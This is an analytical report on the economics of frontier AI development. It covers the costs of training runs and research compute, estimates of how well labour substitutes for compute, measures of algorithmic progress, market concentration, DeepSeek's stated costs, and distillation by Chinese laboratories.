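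The cost depends heavily on how fully the chips are used. A speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It assumes even less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts. At 20% of the maximum, the same 10²⁶ FLOP cost $280 million, and at 10% they cost $560 million. As developers move more of their training to reinforcement learning, FLOP counts become a less reliable guide to cost.

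### What the price of the run leaves out

The price of the final run leaves out research compute and large runs that fail or produce models the company never releases. Cottier and colleagues estimated that including these brings the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. They drew on evidence from two models. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, smaller models took about 63% of the compute.

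OpenAI's spending suggests a much higher multiple for a company at the frontier. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, and its accounts showed another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which puts research compute for 2024 at $2 billion and total R&D compute at about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced over the following months cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the R&D total by Denain and Wu's calculation. Those models included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo.

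The other 90% went on experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release. The final runs therefore accounted for only a small part of what OpenAI spent to produce its models and prepare their successors. Some of the research was for later models, so these figures don't show that each model needs ten times the compute of its final run.

The figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. A total compute bill of around $6–7 billion is still plausible, because OpenAI made large losses that year on about $3.7 billion in revenue.

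To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending over a year, and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but Z.ai's doesn't, and the ranges of error are wide. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a guess about one video model; without its video models, the share would be about 12%. All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the final run, so a rival that could skip that exploration would spend far less.

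The developer also has to obtain the chips. Few companies can rent out 32,000 connected chips, so the developer generally has to buy them or reserve them for a long period. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the run. The owner can use the chips again, so most of the $800 million isn't a cost of GPT-4, but someone has to raise it in advance and will lose much of it if the model fails. A complete one-gigawatt data centre, the scale on which the leading companies now build, takes about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

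Developers have so far limited how many more chips they need by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which raise the amortised cost without requiring more chips. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, developers will need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

Anthropic also spent an estimated $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Unlike research, serving users brings in money directly, and Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.5 billion. A new entrant has no such revenue at first, but it also has few users to serve, so inference is less of an obstacle to entry than the other costs.

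Applied to the example of 10²⁶ FLOP, these costs look roughly like this:

| What the figure covers | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run on rented chips | 69 million chip-hours at $2 | $140 million |
| All compute for developing the model | 2.2 times the final run (range 1.2–4) | $310 million ($170–560 million) |
| Compute and research staff | $310 million, with staff at 29–49% of the total | $430–600 million |
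| Buying the cluster | 32,000 chips at $40,000 | $1.3 billion |
| R&D compute of a company like OpenAI in 2024 | final runs at 9.6% of the total | $1.4 billion |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The staff figure is probably somewhat high, because Cottier and colleagues calculated the staff share from amortised costs, while the example uses rental prices. Even so, the lowest and highest cost estimates for the same model differ by a factor of ten.

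### How reliable the estimates are

Few developers have published both the hardware they used and the price they paid, so outsiders can rarely check their methods for estimating costs. Cottier and colleagues found two cases where they could. Meta's log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with an amortised estimate of $700,000 and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. BLOOM's final run cost about $1.2 million, based on its share of the project's energy use and a €3 million grant, and one estimate was higher than this and the other lower. Both models cost at most a twentieth as much as GPT-4, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how well the methods work for the most expensive runs.

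For models trained on ordinary commercial chips, Cottier and colleagues think the true amortised cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. That puts GPT-4 between $12 million and $160 million. The costs of Google's models are even harder to estimate, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't sell them. The team guessed that each chip cost about $5,000, the average of an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. When they left out the models trained on Google's chips, the estimated growth in training costs rose to about threefold a year.

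When the team asked cloud companies for rental quotes, the offers were negotiable and could be far below the list price. The team therefore approximated rental prices with the list price for a three-year commitment, even for developers who might have committed for less time. A developer with a special partnership, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, might pay a different price. All the estimates exclude data-centre buildings, purchases of training data and interest on borrowed money.

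For newer models, the amount of compute is often a guess. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used that remark to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

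The trend can also depend on a handful of models, though Cottier and colleagues got similar growth rates when they used the top three, five or 20 models instead of the top ten. Their forecast for 2027 starts from a single model, GPT-4, so any error in its estimated cost carries through to the result. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a slightly faster pace for the largest models, equivalent to 2.8 times a year. Over four years, using a growth rate of 2.8 times a year instead of 2.4 nearly doubles the forecast.

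The choice of models creates a subtler bias. A model counts as "frontier" in this work if it used a great deal of compute, regardless of what it can do. The sample may therefore leave out developers who reach the same ability with less compute, in which case the trend describes the biggest spenders and misses the cheapest way to reach the frontier.

These errors affect individual cost estimates much more than the overall trend. Even if GPT-4 cost four times its central estimate and Grok 4 cost half of its estimate, the cost of the largest runs would still have risen from under a million dollars in the mid-2010s to hundreds of millions.

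### The cost of staying at the frontier

In an older projection, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that waited two years could reach the same ability for about a sixteenth of what the leader paid.

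A developer that wants to stay level with the leaders has to keep paying for the next model, and the research behind it, before rivals catch up with the last one. This spending can rise even when final training runs get smaller, so the cost of a flagship model's final run can be a misleading guide to the cost of competing. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

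Total compute budgets have grown faster than the cost of single runs. By You's estimate, they have grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some compute spending pays for serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went to serving customers. The remaining $6 billion or so is about 12 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

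A publicly funded laboratory with CERN's budget could rent the chips for several runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every year, but it could not have paid for even two months of Anthropic's R&D compute in early 2026.

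## Economic models of compute, ideas and market structure

A laboratory with CERN's budget could hire excellent researchers, but it would have far fewer chips than Anthropic. Whether the researchers could make up for the missing chips depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists usually study substitution with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of each input. For AI research, the inputs are research compute (K) and research labour (L), and the output is progress in methods.

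### How far researchers can replace chips

The usual choice is a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, γ is the weight on compute (between 0 and 1), and σ is the elasticity. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory with plenty of one needs little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is the form of Greenblatt's labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

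Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, then increases its number of researchers tenfold without buying any chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents inside the bracket are −1, so effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its old level.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
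| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, hiring alone cannot more than double the pace. After a tenfold increase in labour, an extra unit of compute adds 100 times as much as an extra unit of labour at an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much at 1, and about three times as much at 2. With equal weights the formula is symmetrical, so if a government bought ten times the chips for the same researchers, an extra unit of labour would add more than an extra unit of compute by the same multiples.

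Forecasters often assume a value for the elasticity of substitution rather than estimating it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of US R&D spending. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also starts from 1, then examines what happens if scientists are harder to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks in AI research as complements, so the tasks AI can't yet do slow down the rest.

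### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at real laboratories. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at this rate:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

θ is a constant, φ captures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ captures the waste when many people work in parallel. If compute and labour are complements, a fixed stock of chips caps F however many AI researchers a laboratory runs.

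Nobody can observe F directly, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what laboratories bought as prices changed. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the model implies that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope of that line is the elasticity. The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. In those years the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more compute per employee. The estimated slope was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

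Whitfill and Wu then redefined the compute input as the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run. Researchers often have to test an idea at close to the size of the best current models, so this number may matter more to a laboratory than its total research compute. If its research compute and the size of a frontier run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each experiment has also become more expensive, because frontier runs grew faster than chip prices fell. With this definition, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers can't substitute for experiments at all.

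So one dataset implies that a laboratory short of chips can hire its way out, and also that it can't. The data are too weak to decide between them:

- The headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers.
- Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.
- Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

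The last of these assumptions matters most, because both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. A ratio that differed from the assumed one but stayed steady would do no harm, since it would only change the equation's constant. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same level throughout, so the second estimate in effect depends only on how headcount changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

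The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 indicates complements rather than substitutes. The data also come from four laboratories that all grew quickly in the same decade, so they provide much less information than 27 independent observations would.

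The development costs in the previous section allow a rough cross-check. At an elasticity of 1, each input's share of spending stays the same when prices change. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the staff share barely moved although computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, which suggests an elasticity near 1. But two models are too few to settle the question, and those costs include the final training run. Better data may be coming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Several years of such figures from several companies could replace the one-third assumption.

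On present evidence, the elasticity could be well below or well above 1. The second definition seems closer to how laboratories work, and Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical reason to prefer it. If total compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

A second line of research measures how quickly methods improve, without examining the inputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They first had to put old and new models on one scale, because most tests become too easy within a couple of years. From 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. A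 model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. Because the sets of models scored on different tests overlap, the method can also compare models that were never scored on the same test.

The next step separates compute from methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes built the same way, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

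At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year after that. Renting chips for the final training run would cost about $140 million today, $23 million next year and $4 million the year after, even if chips got no cheaper.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Two of the Llama generations imply four- or fivefold progress a year and the third implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is from no progress to fiftyfold. They also found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have contributed around 0.3 units of that, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Better methods therefore probably account for slightly more than half of the improvement, but the data are compatible with anything from a fifth to nine-tenths.

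### Methods that need large computers

The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the inventions responsible.

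Researchers trained small models with and without each well-known improvement. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even after the researchers added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

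They then compared how performance improves with scale for the transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the advantage reached 352-fold. At that size, allocating compute according to the Chinchilla rule added a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together added a factor of 2.6.

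These factors multiply to about 3,360. The two that depend on training scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods brought perhaps a twentyfold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

If this result holds, published research has helped rich laboratories far more than poor ones. A small laboratory might even discard a good idea because it looks useless at the only size the laboratory can afford to test.

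However, the study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest models had 29 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for Chinchilla. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers and have largely abandoned LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. A factor of about 6.5 in the earlier estimate remains unexplained.

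The direction of causation is also open to dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that laboratories may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If their budgets had been flat, they might have looked for methods that work well on small computers. In that case, the history is better evidence of what researchers chose to look for than of what small laboratories could achieve.

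The dependence on scale matters less over short periods. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. At the 2025 size of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain from the new methods might be 2.5 times. One year's growth in compute inflates the measured gain only a little, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared methods across a decade in which training runs grew enormously.

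### Anthropic's claim about algorithms

Writing for Anthropic on 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the FLOP figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

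Kaplan's data also show models improving without better pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different texts, and the test settings varied.

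Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show a similar pattern. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight models of equal pretraining quality, capability still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so neither comparison isolates the contribution of ideas.

Kaplan's statements are compatible, because laboratories find better methods by running experiments, and experiments require chips. The usual measure of algorithmic progress counts only the compute used to train the model itself. If a company spends a billion dollars on experiments and discovers how to halve the cost of training, this measure will show a twofold algorithmic gain but exclude the billion dollars.

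Anthropic's spending fits this explanation. It spent roughly $6 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. Ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion at the rental prices used earlier, or $2.8 billion if the chips worked at half the assumed speed. Even at the higher figure, more than half would have gone to other things, such as experiments and models that Anthropic has not released. In the formula Tadepalli uses, quadrupling research compute with the same researchers makes progress nearly 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45).

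Kaplan's account is harder to reconcile with that of Gundlach and colleagues. If improvements in methods depend on ever larger runs, they should stop at a company that keeps most of its runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's apparently haven't stopped, which counts against the strongest version of that view. The contradiction is only partial, because a method could need a very large computer without needing a larger one every year, and 10²⁶ FLOP is still more than 7,000 times the size of the 2023 run to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

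Anthropic's experience may not generalise. According to IT之家, the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but outsiders can't check this because the rivals' figures are secret. Its statement also doesn't show that a laboratory with few chips could have found the same methods. The evidence is consistent with research compute being the scarce input.

### Why the market might concentrate

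If staying at the frontier takes billions of dollars in research compute, only companies that can earn or raise that much can stay there. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) analysed how these costs shape the market. A developer pays a large fixed cost to create a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a low cost for each answer. Developers therefore have economies of scale, since a $1 billion development bill comes to $1,000 per customer with a million customers and $10 with a hundred million. They also have economies of scope, because one model can write code, edit text and give health advice, which spreads the fixed cost of creating it over many products.

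High fixed costs limit the number of competitors. If customers together pay $40 billion a year above the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $5 billion a year, the market can support eight developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles, the market can support only four, unless it doubles too. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the cost or the market would grow faster. Developers also partly choose how much to spend. When revenue rises, the leaders can spend it on outdoing each other, so a larger market does not necessarily make room for more companies.

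They identify several other forces that favour the leaders:

- Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a company with more chips also finds it easier to hire.
- Customers tend to stay with the service they already use, and their data can help to improve it.
- Cloud companies and chipmakers that own, invest in or sign exclusive contracts with AI developers could deny computing power to rivals.
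- A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and it could let the leader pull steadily further ahead.

Network effects, which helped create earlier internet monopolies, are weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among AI laboratories. GPT-4 had a clear lead when they circulated their first draft in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare two answers and choose the better one. Users were expected to prefer the top model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which showed that a newcomer with enough money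 could reach the top ranks.

OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. Such prices leave almost nothing to pay for development, so they can last only until investors stop covering the losses or some companies drop out. Signs of companies dropping out had already appeared in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, as did Google with Character.ai.

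### The market in late 2026

Fixed costs have risen much as Korinek and Vipra expected, but the largest sums are in companies' long-term commitments rather than in individual training runs. Korinek and Vipra wrote that simple extrapolation could lead to a trillion-dollar model by the end of the decade. So far, the most expensive known training runs have cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. In *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) cites an estimate by the technology news site The Information that Anthropic has signed $517 billion of compute deals, alongside a figure of $750 billion for OpenAI. For comparison, Korinek and Vipra put the whole market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023.

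The market has not tipped to a single company. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together held 69% of the market. Google had 7%, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. Anthropic's spending on compute is now close to OpenAI's and is growing faster (You). An early lead in customers was evidently not enough to keep out a well-funded rival.

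The leading models were also close in capability, at least a year ago. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all had models in that group. Large fixed costs and a fast-growing market would produce this kind of competition among a few very rich companies. The market is far from a monopoly, but a university or a small state has little chance of competing at the top.

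Of the predictions, the feedback loop has the most new evidence. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's investigation as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

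The loop can produce a monopoly only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also been falling several times faster since early 2026, so Anthropic may not be the only one speeding up. The two measures aren't comparable, and neither shows which company is gaining on the other.

Secrecy could widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories shared their research on model design quite freely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that competition ended this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up as chips and methods improve for everyone. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, catching up could take much longer, but it still happens eventually as long as some progress is shared.

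## Laboratories that came close to the frontier on small budgets

A few laboratories have come close to the frontier with far less money than the leaders, so they help test the claim that only the richest can compete. A laboratory would refute that claim outright only if it matched the best models as they came out, on a small total budget and without learning from a richer laboratory's models. One that matches them months later, or by learning from a richer laboratory's models, shows only that catching up costs less than reaching the frontier first.

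### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case is DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length, in January 2025. CTV News reported that DeepSeek's low stated costs led investors around the world to sell technology shares because they feared that Nvidia and other leading companies would lose their dominance.

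According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens accounted for 2.664 million of those hours and took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 hours, and later training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

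The number of chip-hours is believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the usual rule of thumb puts its pretraining at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that takes 2.3 million chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million with a different formula and concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the known scaling laws. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times the compute to train on the same text, though it would probably have been stronger.

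V3's cost also fits the general fall in costs. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 should have taken about a twenty-third of the original compute 21 months after its release. That compute would cost $1.7 million based on the amortised estimate of GPT-4's cost, or roughly twice as much at rental prices. V3 cost somewhat more, but it was also a better model than GPT-4.

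### What the stated cost leaves out

The $5.6 million excludes salaries, experiments, failed runs and the purchase of chips. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, which includes servers and networking, 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million. DeepSeek could also draw on High-Flyer's resources. The fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, reportedly for around 1 billion yuan (some $150 million), before American export controls stopped such sales in 2022.

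DeepSeek later published a cost for R1 too, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives as $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would pay for about 12 days on the 512 H800 chips DeepSeek used. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek also used A100 chips to prepare a smaller prototype, and that outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

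A rough calculation reaches the lower part of that range. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 together implies R&D compute spending of $26–61 million. This is a guess based on three other companies, and it excludes staff costs.

Other developers have reported modest final training runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists chip-hours for several of them. The table converts these to dollars at $2 per chip-hour and includes Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 for comparison.

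| Model | Developer | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 (reinforcement learning only) | MiniMax | 0.26 million | $0.5 million |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | OpenAI | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Swiss public institutions | about 6 million | $12 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 246 million | $490 million |

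OpenAI used fewer chip-hours to train gpt-oss, an open-weight model, than DeepSeek used for V3, yet OpenAI's research budget ran to billions of dollars. A lab can therefore spend little on a final training run and still spend heavily on research. Apertus was a much weaker model than V3, even though it took about twice as much compute and its developers had a decent budget by DeepSeek's published standard. Something besides the size of the final run must therefore explain the gap in quality.

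DeepSeek kept V3's costs down partly through new methods. The model stores earlier text more compactly, which makes it cheaper to run, and uses a variant of mixture of experts, which makes it cheaper to train. DeepSeek's engineers designed both methods, even though the company had far fewer chips than OpenAI. DeepSeek still needed thousands of chips and a patient owner.

### The gap in late 2026

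Chinese open-weight models are now much closer substitutes for the leading products. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they think GLM 5.3, from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic over $65 billion a year in revenue.

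Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. A Mozilla report put the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap is wider in computer security, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in that field.

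These figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues warn against scoring every model on one fixed set, because each benchmark is a product of its time. A test that has become too easy makes a follower look closer to the leaders than it is. Comparisons of released models also miss any stronger models that the leaders use only internally.

In Raschka's chart, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot, so wealth does not guarantee a model close to the frontier. However, a single model is weak evidence, and Amazon has also invested billions in Anthropic.

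The Chinese models are cheap to use. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), AI agents worked for a month on simulating living cells and processed 75 billion tokens with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash. At list prices this cost about $3,300, or less than five cents per million tokens. About 98% of the tokens were repeated text that DeepSeek had stored and charged for at a much lower rate, so fresh text costs much more per token. The price of using a model also isn't a measure of what it cost to develop.

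Several well-known Chinese models of 2024 and 2025 were trained on American-designed chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax and the search company Baidu all used H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market until Washington banned their sale in 2023. The Chinese technology company Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its Pangu Ultra models on its own Ascend chips. It is less clear which chips were used to train the Chinese models of late 2026. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips among the American inputs to Chinese models, along with espionage and the output of American models.

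### Learning from a richer laboratory's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. This can save a great deal of compute. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, a developer using reinforcement learning pays for a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from. The developer pays for only one answer if a teacher can already solve the problem.

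*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how Chinese researchers use the output of US models to train their own. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. The team used these to improve a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. If the o1 answers averaged 5,000 tokens each, they cost about $1,500 at o1's price of $60 per million tokens.

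That price is a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent to develop o1. The student model's developer trains it on the teacher's outputs and avoids most of the research behind them, including the failed experiments that use much of a leading laboratory's R&D compute. But this method works only for abilities that some teacher model already has, so a laboratory trying to build the first model with a new ability must pay for the research itself. Leading laboratories can distil their own large models into smaller ones, which makes their products cheaper to run but does not extend their lead.

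Laboratories that distill a leading model still need a capable student model and the chips to train it. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. (The NSA and CISA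 are the American agencies for signals intelligence and for cybersecurity.)

The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also allegedly sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide a user's location. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data. They also advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable.

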